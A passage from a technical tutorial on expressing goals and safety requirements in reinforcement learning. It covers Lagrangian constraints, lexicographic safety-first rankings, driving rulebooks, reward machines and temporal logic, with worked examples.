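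A robot may also be unable to meet a limit until it has trained for a while. Kim and colleagues use an algorithm that adds the logarithm of the gap between each cost and its limit to the objective. This logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over the limit, so they temporarily move any broken limit to just above the robot's current cost, then tighten it as the robot improves.

The weights that Lagrangian methods place on limit violations tend to swing because they respond to past violations, and the policy then takes time to respond to the weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a weight that reacts too slowly lets the policy break its limits. PID control, a common remedy from control engineering, bases the weight on the current excess and its rate of change as well as on the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian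 Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced the swings in simulated tasks.

Reacting to the current excess can also break the tie between A and B. Ramirez and colleagues note that it is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. At a price of 2, if the robot follows A with probability $q$, the objective becomes

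$$4-\frac{\rho}{2}\,(4q-1)^2$$

for a moderate positive constant $\rho$, and it is highest only at $q=1/4$. This is no longer a weighted sum, because the square applies to the policy's average cost.

### Should limits replace fixed penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that, as with the balanced policy, there may be no weights that lead to the right answer. In their example, the goal is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Every fixed penalty selects an end of the range, except one for which the two ends tie. The Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier found the right $x$ for all eight limits they tested.

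Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights take a lot of effort to tune. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights tested came within a percentage point of this target, but 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes for updating the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. The classifier was 84% accurate with the Lagrangian method, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight.

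Another of their experiments is less convincing. They needed seven training runs to find a penalty that made a neural network keep about half its connections, but accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, so removing too many connections did almost no harm. The run they accepted kept 50.5%, slightly over the limit, although the previous run had met the limit with 46.9%.

Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on any experiment. Lowering a penalty weight looks like software tuning even when it relaxes a safety requirement, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change, and others can check whether the system meets the new limit.

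Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice for preferences with no natural threshold. Kim and colleagues used a penalty for smoothness, while Panchal and colleagues gave it limits. Fixed penalties are also simpler and often work well enough, although the Lagrangian method added only about 2% and 5% to training time in two tests. Constrained training can oscillate, which Ramirez and colleagues say calls for better constrained methods. A system that meets a limit in training may also break it later, but they reply that penalties don't solve this problem either.

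Their criticism doesn't cover penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. In the example with A and B, suppose the designer subtracts $\kappa$ times the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds 1. The mixture with a quarter A is then the best choice for any $\kappa$ above 2, so a wide range of fixed weights can work if the formula includes the limit. Huang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, P3O, with a weight of 1. It met both of their limits but took longer to train than the Lagrangian method. However, the penalty has to apply to the excess of the average. If the designer penalized each run's excess separately, every run of A would lose $3\kappa$ points, and the best policy would again be always A or always B, except at a single value of $\kappa$.

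## Safety ranked strictly above everything else

An engineer who limits falls or collisions has to choose a number. If it is too low, no policy can meet it, and if it is too high, the robot has no reason to be any safer than the limit requires. Lexical priority needs no such number. The agent makes itself as safe as it can, then pursues reward only among the policies that tie for safest. (Most papers call this a lexicographic objective, because dictionaries also order words by the first letter on which they differ.)

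Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what kind of reward can express a strict ranking of safety above everything else. Their example is a small planning problem in which an agent moves between neighbouring states for four steps. Grey states give a reward. Green, red and blue states are dangerous, and each time the agent leaves one, there is a 10% chance of an unsafe event.

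From the green state, the agent could go right for a high reward, but it goes left because that is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the larger reward. A run that leaves one dangerous state stays safe with probability 0.9, a run that leaves two stays safe with probability 0.81, and no reward, however large, makes up for the difference.

### An outcome that no gain can offset

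The continuity axiom, which appeared earlier as the assumption of a break-even probability, rules out preferences like these. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be gambles, with $p$ at least as good as $q$ and $q$ at least as good as $r$. Continuity requires some probability $\alpha$ for which

$$\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\approx q,$$

where $\approx$ means indifference. In the earlier driving test, $p$ is arriving, $q$ is staying parked, $r$ is a crash and $\alpha$ is the break-even probability.

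Shakerinava and colleagues replace this with an axiom they call Safety First. It posits an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that any chance of it is worse than any gamble without it:

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\prec q\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0\text{ and all safe }p,q.$$

Suppose avoiding a crash ranks strictly above everything else, and arriving is better than staying parked. If $\alpha$ is the probability of arriving without a crash, driving is worse than parking whenever $\alpha$ is below 1 and better when $\alpha$ is exactly 1. There is therefore no break-even probability at which the two are equally good.

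Safety First only compares a risky option with a risk-free one, so comparing two risky options also requires the independence axiom. In the planning example, a run that is safe with probability 0.9 and one that is safe with probability 0.81 share a 10% chance of disaster, which independence lets us remove. The rest of the first run is certain to be safe, while the rest of the second is safe with probability 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, so the first ranks higher by Safety First. The same steps work for any two gambles, so the safer one always ranks higher, and reward matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

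The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an ordered list of expected utilities can represent any preferences that are complete, transitive and independent, even if they are not continuous. The first entry on which two lists differ decides the comparison. If the preferences are also continuous, one entry is enough, as in the classical theory. Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite list, which is correct when there are finitely many outcomes. But the list would have to be infinite if every longer run were infinitely better than every shorter one. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's result and treats finite lists as a separate case.

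When outcomes are compared by safety first and reward second, there is no exchange rate between the two. A designer can add any multiple of the safety entry to the reward entry without changing any comparison, because the reward entries matter only when the safety entries are equal, and then both reward entries change by the same amount.

### Rewards as pairs of numbers

If there is a single worst outcome, the utility vector needs only two entries. A safe outcome gets $(0,u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one gets $(-1,0)$. The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster. All disasters get the same utility, so an agent that can't avoid one has no reason to make it less severe.

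To turn utilities into step-by-step rewards, Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom, which says that past events never reverse a preference about the future. If an event $e$ doesn't end the run and $\tau$ is everything after it, then

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\bigl(u_1(\tau),\;(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

Suppose a step gives 5 points, and the rest of the run has a 90% chance of staying safe and gives 20 points if it does. Then $u_1(\tau)$ is −0.1 and $u_2(\tau)$ is $0.9\times20=18$. Without discounting, the step adds $0.9\times5=4.5$ to the second entry, so the pair for the whole run is (−0.1, 22.5). The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the chance that the rest of the run stays safe, and it scales the step's points because a later disaster cancels them. In CaRL, by contrast, a car that crashes keeps the points it has already earned.

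Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, as with an ordinary reward, some policy that never randomises and uses only the current state is optimal from every starting point. Such a policy can be found by deleting all but the safest actions in each state, then solving what is left as an ordinary problem with one reward. Under a limit on average cost, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the earlier mixture of A and B, and may depend on where the run starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which a strict ranking satisfies but limits on averages violate.

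Their proof assumes that the multipliers on future utility are below 1, but the multiplier on safety in the two-entry form is exactly 1. For runs with a fixed maximum length, such as the four-step example, the conclusion still holds if the state includes the number of steps left.

### Why one number can't hold the ranking

Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a ranking that puts one concern strictly above another when both vary continuously. Such a function would have to give each level of safety its own interval on the number line, bounded by the values it assigns to two different levels of reward, and none of these intervals could overlap. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that the line can't contain that many separate intervals. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But all fractions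 can be listed one after another, which is impossible for the real numbers, so there are too few fractions to cover a continuous range of safety levels.

The proof needs a continuum of safety levels. If safety is a whole number, such as the number $n$ of people hurt, and comfort $c$ lies between 0 and 1, then $c-2n$ ranks outcomes correctly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a similar fact to rank whether an action is permitted above the agent's own value for it, with a function that compresses that value.

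When outcomes are uncertain, safety again varies continuously, because the probability of hurting someone can take any value from 0 to 1. Under $c-2n$, a ride that is 0.1 more comfortable is worth a 4% chance of injuring someone.

### A very large weight

A practical engineer may reply that a big enough weight on safety does the same job. As noted for LexMax, it does when there are only finitely many policies to compare. Let $g$ be the smallest nonzero difference in safety between two policies, and $D$ the largest difference in reward. A weight $W$ on safety always puts the safer policy first if

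$$W\,g>D,$$

and when two policies are equally safe, the safety terms cancel and reward decides. With a smallest gap of 0.001 and a largest reward difference of 100, the weight must exceed 100,000.

Suppose someone uses the same agent in a new setting where the smallest safety gap is 0.0001. A weight just above 100,000 makes that gap worth about 10 points, so the agent takes the riskier option whenever it adds more than that in other rewards. The weight would have to exceed a million to keep safety first.

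A large weight keeps the loss small, as it did for LexMax. Here the agent never gives up more than 0.001 of safety, so the engineer can fairly defend the weight to anyone who finds that loss acceptable. But differences in safety between options shrink quickly when an accident requires several rare events. If an accident takes three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, preventing it improves safety by one in a million, and the weight must exceed 100 million to keep safety first. A state with a 10% risk of an accident is then worth about −10 million points. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are a whole point apart, so smaller differences in reward are lost to rounding and the agent can no longer break ties properly.

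A designer who knows the environment can calculate the weight instead of guessing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes work by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that sets the penalty for unsafe states from the environment's controllability (roughly, how much the agent's actions determine what happens) and its diameter (roughly, how long it takes to get from one state to another). Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They argue for two entries because they want a reward that is right in every environment.

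Whole-number scores suit the large-weight method because the smallest gap between them is 1. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to improve scientific ideas, scores each idea on five primary and four secondary items. Its reward, which it calls lexicographic, is the number of primary items met if that is at least four, and otherwise the total number of items met. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items therefore gets 7, while one that meets all five primary items gets 5. Giving five points per primary item and one per secondary item would rank them correctly, at 19 and 25.

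### Learning a strict ranking

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduces two families of learning algorithms for strictly ranked objectives. The value-based family resembles the version of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning described earlier that keeps every action whose value is close enough to the best. Here, an action's safety value must be within a tolerance $\tau$ of the safest action's.

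The learner needs the tolerance $\tau$ because estimated values almost never tie exactly. To guarantee that the learner eventually finds the right policy, $\tau$ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. (The printed condition includes gaps of zero, which would rule out the ties that the method exists to break, so Skalse and colleagues presumably mean nonzero gaps.) The same gap determines how large a weight has to be, and they acknowledge that a designer generally can't know it in advance. They also prove that for any $\tau$ the final loss in the top reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 could reduce the top reward by up to 0.1.

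The policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. They improve safety first, then improve reward more slowly while keeping safety close to the best level the agent has reached so far, rather than to a limit set by the designer. They use Lagrange multipliers, so at any moment the agent is optimizing a weighted sum, but the weights keep changing.

Skalse and colleagues compared both families with three constrained methods, running each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated tests. In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and slips in a random direction 10% of the time. In Intersection, a car earns 10 points for crossing dense traffic and incurs a cost of 1 per collision.

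| Test | Value-based ranking | Policy-based ranking | Constrained methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Safe, with the most reward of the safe methods | Safe, with less reward | RCPO and AproPO safe, VaR_AC less so |
| GridNav | Safest, but no reward | Less safe, with the most reward | RCPO and VaR_AC about as safe as the policy-based versions, with less reward; AproPO poor on both |
| Intersection | About as many collisions as a random driver | The same, with one version among the top earners | The same, with RCPO among the top earners |

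These results suggest that strict rankings are learnable, but they don't show that a ranking works better than a limit. The constrained methods had to meet set limits while the others had to minimise cost, so the algorithms were solving slightly different problems.

In GridNav, the safest learner may have followed the ranking exactly. Random slips probably make most routes to the goal slightly riskier than staying well away from the unsafe squares, and under that ranking no reward at the goal can offset the extra risk.

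In the Intersection environment, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions, and they pursued reward anyway. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It seems like the wrong way for a car to fail, because a learner that can't find a safer action treats its options as equally safe and pursues reward, even though some may be more dangerous than others.

Newer work extends the method. *LPPG-RL* (2025) handles continuous states and actions by choosing policy updates that don't conflict with higher priorities. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* proves bounds on how far a learner falls short of the best strategy.

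### Rulebooks for driving

Driving involves many concerns, and engineers may have no view on how some of them rank. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the rulebook format that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a complete outcome violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the violation might be the time spent speeding, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess over the limit. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still reduces the violation when the car can't avoid a collision.

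A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
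| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and length ranks lowest. The rules on lanes and clearance rank in the middle, with neither above the other. This order makes path a the worst and puts c above d, but it leaves b unranked against c and d. If an engineer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the car takes b and squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, it takes c.

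Engineers can also give two rules equal rank and merge them, for example with a weighted sum. NuTonomy did this for lane changes near a junction, adding the amount of turning to a penalty for changing lanes late. Weighted sums are therefore still useful within a rank, for concerns that people are willing to trade against each other.

The ranking can have unsettling effects. In one simulated test, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions it was to blame for ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there, with a higher speed at impact. Because the ranking is strict, such a car would have a violent crash caused by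 someone else rather than even a minor one it caused itself.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion. They argue that public debate and regulation should settle the priorities that involve safety and liability. The order may also depend on the situation, so *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, offers its group orderings only as baselines.

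### The car that never leaves the garage

If lowering the probability of a crash ranks above everything else, a car will stay parked, because a parked car is less likely to crash than a moving one. On the road, moving a few centimetres further from the kerb or driving slightly slower also changes the risk, so two actions are almost never exactly equal in safety and lower-ranked concerns almost never affect the choice. The planning example avoids this problem because every dangerous state carries a risk of exactly 10%. If going right from the red state carried an extra risk of one in a billion, the agent would go left, whatever the reward on the right.

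Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, also find a strict order too rigid, because it rules out even a minimal risk for a large saving. They add slack, an amount $\delta$ by which the agent may fall short of the best value on a higher-ranked objective to do better on a lower-ranked one. To keep the total loss within $\delta$, they let each action fall short by at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. With a slack of one in a million on crash risk, the car could leave the garage for a trip whose crash risk is no higher than that.

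Wray and colleagues tested the idea on street maps of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but the planner has 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. As intended, the planner chose direct routes for alert drivers and longer, self-driving routes for tired ones. But the 10 seconds apply to travel time, and Wray and colleagues recommend no slack when a tired driver's safety is at stake, so the test provides little evidence about slack on safety itself.

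Slack gives up consistency. Suppose an agent has a slack of 0.001 on crash risk and three routes to choose from:

| Route | Crash risk | Time |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0010 | 30 minutes |
| Y | 0.0018 | 20 minutes |
| Z | 0.0025 | 10 minutes |

X is the safest route, so the agent may accept a risk of up to 0.0020, and it chooses Y. If roadworks close X, Y becomes the safest, the permitted risk rises to 0.0028, and the agent switches to Z. Its choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is open, even though it wouldn't take X. Comparing two routes at a time is no better, because the agent then prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Slack also makes the agent ignore differences in risk within the margin, so it would accept nearly 0.001 of extra risk to save one second.

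Another reply is to ignore negligible risks, for example by treating anything below one in a million as zero. Skalse and colleagues mention storing Q-values at low precision, which is a simple way to do something similar because rounding creates the ties. Rounding to fixed steps avoids the cycle among X, Y and Z, but it gives the agent no reason to reduce risks that are already below the cut-off. Ten thousand decisions that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million add up to a risk of almost 1%. Rounding also removes much of the case against a large weight. Rounded risks that differ must differ by at least one step, so a large enough weight on a policy's rounded risk reproduces the ranking exactly.

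Rulebooks avoid the problem another way, by comparing rule violations instead of probabilities. Two paths that both stay in lane and leave enough clearance have exactly zero violations of those rules, even if one is slightly riskier, so comfort and speed can decide between them. Such ties seem common. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compared two planners using five strictly ranked rules in 150 ordinary driving scenarios. Both planners met all five rules in most scenarios, and they tied in 117.

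This reply gives up the aim of being as safe as possible. Once a car obeys every rule, the ranking gives it no reason to be more careful, and whoever decided how much clearance is enough has already traded some safety for progress. The zeros also depend on knowing the outcome. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classical theory covers deterministic settings. If a planner instead ranks manoeuvres by their average violation over possible outcomes, almost every manoeuvre scores above zero because it has some small chance of a collision, and the top-ranked choice is again to stay in the garage.

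## Errands that must all be done, in order: reward machines

A strict ranking settles which concern gives way when two conflict, but some goals are errands with several parts that must all be done. The right next move then depends on which parts the agent has already finished. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposes stating such goals with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks which steps of a task are done and gives out reward accordingly.

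The running example is a simulated office, a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent moves one square at a time. It picks up coffee at either of two coffee stations, picks up mail at another square, and delivers what it is carrying by stepping on the office square. It breaks any decoration it steps on. The hardest task is to deliver both coffee and mail without breaking anything.

Suppose a designer gives 1 point each for stepping on the coffee station, the mail square and the office. The whole errand is worth at most 3 points. But an agent that keeps stepping off the coffee station and back on collects a point every second step. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in these experiments, those points add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the agent never goes on to the mail square and the office.

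Rewarding each item only once stops this, but the agent can still earn reward for half an errand. Suppose the agent has picked up coffee, the office is 5 steps away, the mail is 10 steps from both, and reaching the office ends the run. Going straight to the office is worth $0.9^5$, about 0.59, while fetching the mail first is worth $0.9^{10}+0.9^{20}$, about 0.47. The agent skips the mail unless the mail's reward is at least 1.35 points. If the mail is 20 steps away, its reward has to be over 4.7 points, so the right weight for the mail depends on the building's layout.

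Giving the reward only once also requires a memory of what the agent has collected. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out for a simpler version of the task, the agent's position alone can't determine the reward. Stepping on the office square completes the errand only if the agent has already been to the right places.

### The machine, state by state

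The machine for this errand has four working states:

| State | Agent has | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Nothing | Coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Nothing | Mail | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Coffee | Mail | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | Mail | Coffee | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ | Both | Office | End | 1 |
| Any | – | Decoration | End | 0 |

Anything else leaves the state unchanged and earns 0, so a second coffee is worth nothing, and neither is a visit to the office with only the mail. (The 2018 drawing of this machine leaves out decorations. The last row comes from the machine for delivering coffee alone.)

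A reward machine consists of a finite set of states $U$, a starting state, a set of final states, and two functions. One function gives the next state, $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, and the other gives the reward, $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the set of events that have just occurred. A separate labelling function detects those events in the environment. In the more general version, each state supplies a reward function instead of a number. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward, including a weighted sum. A larger machine can use a different weighted sum in each state.

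### Making ordinary learning work again

As with the running totals in the taxi example, the Bellman equation holds again once the agent observes the missing memory. Here that memory is the machine's state, which takes only four values. The agent learns a value $Q(s,u,a)$ for each position $s$, machine state $u$ and action $a$, so there are at most 108 × 4 = 432 situations to learn about.

The designer also knows the machine's rules, which allows a shortcut. Where a move takes the agent doesn't depend on what it is carrying. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, the learner can therefore work out what would have happened in every machine state $\bar u$, and move each value towards

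$$\bar r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',\bar u',a'),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar u'$ are the reward and next state that the machine would have produced from $\bar u$. Suppose the agent wanders into the office with nothing. The real experience is worth 0, but replayed from $u_3$ the same step is worth 1, so the agent starts learning how to finish the errand before it has fetched anything. When the values are stored in a table, this method still converges to the best policy.

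In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) measured how much replay helps by counting the training steps each algorithm needed to match the best possible policy, averaged over 30 runs. The longer task was to visit four locations in order, then fetch coffee and mail in either order, then go to the office.

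| Algorithm | Coffee and mail | Longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the machine's state | 355,070 | 1,267,449 |
| The same, with replay | 122,827 | 231,870 |
| QR-MaxRM | 6,087 | 4,107 |

Replay made learning about 3 times as fast on the errand with four working states and 5 times as fast on the one with eight. The paper's own algorithm, QR-MaxRM, also learns a single model of where each move leads and uses it for every machine state. Most of what the agent has to learn in this office is the floor plan, which is the same whether or not the agent has the coffee.

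Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) tested harder movements in *Reward Machines*. A simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two locations, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap. A standard algorithm that received the reward machine's state was still no better than random after 30 million steps. With replay, the robot averaged 9 laps per run.

A hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, managed about 6. Each policy ran the robot at full speed to the next point and overshot, because it earned no reward for being ready to turn round. In the office, the method went to the nearest coffee station even when the other one gave a shorter total route. But it did best when the robot only had to run forwards past a series of markers, where hurrying to each marker does no harm and replay has little to reuse. Replay also takes more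 computing time, about 12 seconds instead of 2.5 for the coffee-and-mail errand.

### What a reward machine repairs

With a reward machine, doing one part of an errand can't make up for skipping another. Delivering coffee without the mail earns nothing, because the agent gets no reward until it delivers both. The machine also keeps the labels that a single merged term would lose, so the designer can see from a log of its states whether failed runs ended without the coffee, without the mail or on the way to the office.

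The agent still adds up rewards over time and averages over runs, so Skalse and Abate's limits apply again once the machine's state counts as part of the current state. A machine can express "all of these, in this order", but not, in general, a strict ranking of averages, a cap on average cost, or MaxMin. If people in the office want their mail on at least 90% of days and otherwise want coffee as fast as possible, no machine that tracks a single day's errand can rank every policy correctly, because the 90% rule concerns the average over many days.

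Even the ban on breaking decorations is not absolute. Suppose one route is a step shorter than another but carries a probability $p$ of slipping onto a decoration. The risk on the shorter route multiplies the expected reward by $1-p$, and the extra step on the longer one multiplies it by 0.9, so the agent takes the shorter route whenever $p$ is below 10%. The ban is absolute only if moves are certain and the agent can finish the errand without breaking anything. If it has no clear route to the office, it scores 0 whether it stays put or breaks a vase.

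### States, detectors and a distant reward

The main drawback of a reward machine is its size. If an agent has to fetch $n$ things in any order, the machine needs a working state for every subset the agent might have collected, or $2^n$ in total. Two things need 4 states, and ten need 1,024. If the order is fixed, $n+1$ states are enough, or 11 for ten things, but then the agent can't pick up whatever is closest.

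One way to manage larger tasks is to let machines call other machines, as a program calls subroutines. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) found in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* that an agent could learn such a hierarchy when learning the equivalent single machine wasn't feasible. A finite machine can't count without limit. It can use extra states to require three coffees, but it can't require as many coffees as letters when neither number has an upper bound.

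Reward machines also need reliable event detection, which Toro Icarte and colleagues assume. A false detection affects only one step in an ordinary reward, but in a reward machine it also changes the state and so affects the rest of the run. If the mail detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm over a 40-step errand is $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. After a false alarm, the agent can earn the full reward for delivering only coffee. If the detector instead misses the mail, an agent carrying both items gets no reward.

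The single reward at the end is a problem too, since an untrained agent may never earn it. Toro Icarte and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that gives each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{current state})$$

to the reward at every step. They calculate the potentials from the machine itself. For the coffee-only errand, the agent gets an extra 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee, 0.1 for each step with coffee, and 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration.

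These shaping rewards can't change which policy is best, because their discounted total is 0.9 whatever the agent does. Standing still forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and breaking a vase on the first step also earns 0.9. The total from the naive points for coffee and mail depends on what the agent does, which is why the agent could collect them endlessly. Shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning and replay in the grid worlds, but it didn't help in the tests with continuous movement.

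### Learning a machine from examples

If writing a reward machine by hand is too hard, an algorithm can try to infer one from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) did this for an office where strong coffee is worth 2 points and weak coffee 1. The algorithm inferred both values correctly but made one mistake. In its machine, an agent that steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee moves to the state for carrying weak coffee instead of failing the errand.

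The error didn't affect the best behaviour in that office, because the best route avoids decorations anyway. But it replaces a ban with a 1-point penalty. In a building where the only way round the decorations is long enough, an agent trained on the inferred machine would walk through them. Examples of good behaviour rarely show what should happen after a violation, so such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice.

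Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote in their later paper that methods for learning reward machines all assumed a correct labelling function, and that it was unclear how to handle noisy events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses that problem for both learning and running a machine. For instructions in ordinary language, the 2018 paper suggested generating random machines with English descriptions and training a network on the pairs to turn spoken commands into policies.

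### Temporal logic and other languages for tasks

A more established way to write such tasks down is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\Diamond$ ("eventually") and $\Box$ ("always") to ordinary logic. The coffee-and-mail errand becomes

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee}\land\Diamond\,\text{office})\;\land\;\Diamond(\text{mail}\land\Diamond\,\text{office})\;\land\;\Box\,\lnot\,\text{decoration}.$$

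The formula is true of a run if the agent gets the coffee and later reaches the office, gets the mail and later reaches the office, and never steps on a decoration. If runs end at delivery, these are exactly the runs that earn a reward of 1 from the machine.

For finite runs, software can translate such formulas into machines. *LTL and Beyond* (2019) proposes reward machines as a common form for several languages, so designers can choose which language to write a task in without needing a new learning algorithm. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) labels each state of a machine with the part of the formula the agent still has to satisfy. If the task is to eventually get coffee and mail, the state after picking up coffee is labeled "eventually get mail".

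Over endless runs, the two differ. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying goals in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One way covers another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. They prove that each of the following five can express a task that the other four can't:

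| Scheme | How it rates a policy | Something it can or can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted total, with rewards that depend on the machine's state | Can't give nearly identical policies very different ratings |
| Temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | Can't strictly rank three deterministic policies if the environment has no randomness |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Can't count anything that happens only early on |
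| Outer non-linear reward | A function of the expected return | Can ask for at least a 50% chance of something and give no credit for more |
| Regularised reward | Expected return plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | Can make an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only best policy |

A guard who patrols the office forever shows how the first two schemes differ. If the guard has a fixed chance of breaking a decoration on each round, however small, one will eventually break, so the probability that "never break a decoration" holds is 0, compared with 1 for a guard who never slips. A discounted reward barely distinguishes the two guards, because most of the breakages happen so far in the future. A formula, however, is only true or false, so it can't make strong coffee worth twice as much as weak coffee. Of the five schemes, only reward machines combine graded rewards with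 a memory of earlier steps.

The comparison ranks only policies that choose actions from the current state of the environment, which in the office means policies that ignore what the agent is carrying. This limits its use for choosing between these schemes, because the machine's state is added to the observation so that the agent can use other policies. Subramani and colleagues write that many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies with memory. They also leave open how hard each scheme is to optimise, and suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

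### Combining values instead of rewards

All these schemes specify the whole goal and then train an agent on it. Training on simple goals once and combining the results would take less training overall. But combining the behaviours directly doesn't work. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that has learned two paths to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight to the big cheese, and it misses both small ones.

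Boolean task algebra, developed by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, combines the learned values of tasks that share a deterministic environment and differ only in which final states count as success. For each task, the agent learns a separate value for ending at each possible goal, with a heavy penalty for ending anywhere else. The minimum of two tasks' values then gives the right values for "and", and the maximum gives those for "or", without further training.

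The agent needs a separate value for each object. Suppose it has learned to fetch blue things and to fetch boxes, and now has to fetch a blue box. If a blue ball and a red box are straight ahead, walking forwards has a high value for both tasks, so the minimum of the two values is also high, even though there is no blue box there. With separate values for each object, the ball has a low value as a box and the red box has a low value as a blue thing, so the minimum is low for both objects.

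But "and" here means that a single final state must satisfy both descriptions. No square in the office is both a coffee station and the mail square, so the minimum of "get coffee" and "get mail" is an impossible task rather than an errand with two stops.

A method for errands comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates whether a system can reach its targets and avoid obstacles. It replaces addition over time with maximums and minimums. Let $r$ be positive when the system is at its target, and let $q$ be positive when it is clear of obstacles. A run that has to reach the target safely by a deadline $T$ scores

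$$J=\max_{s\le T}\,\min\Bigl\{r(x_s),\ \min_{\tau\le s}q(x_\tau)\Bigr\},$$

which is positive only if the system reaches the target at some time $s$ and has met no obstacle by then. The value $V$ is the best score the system can guarantee.

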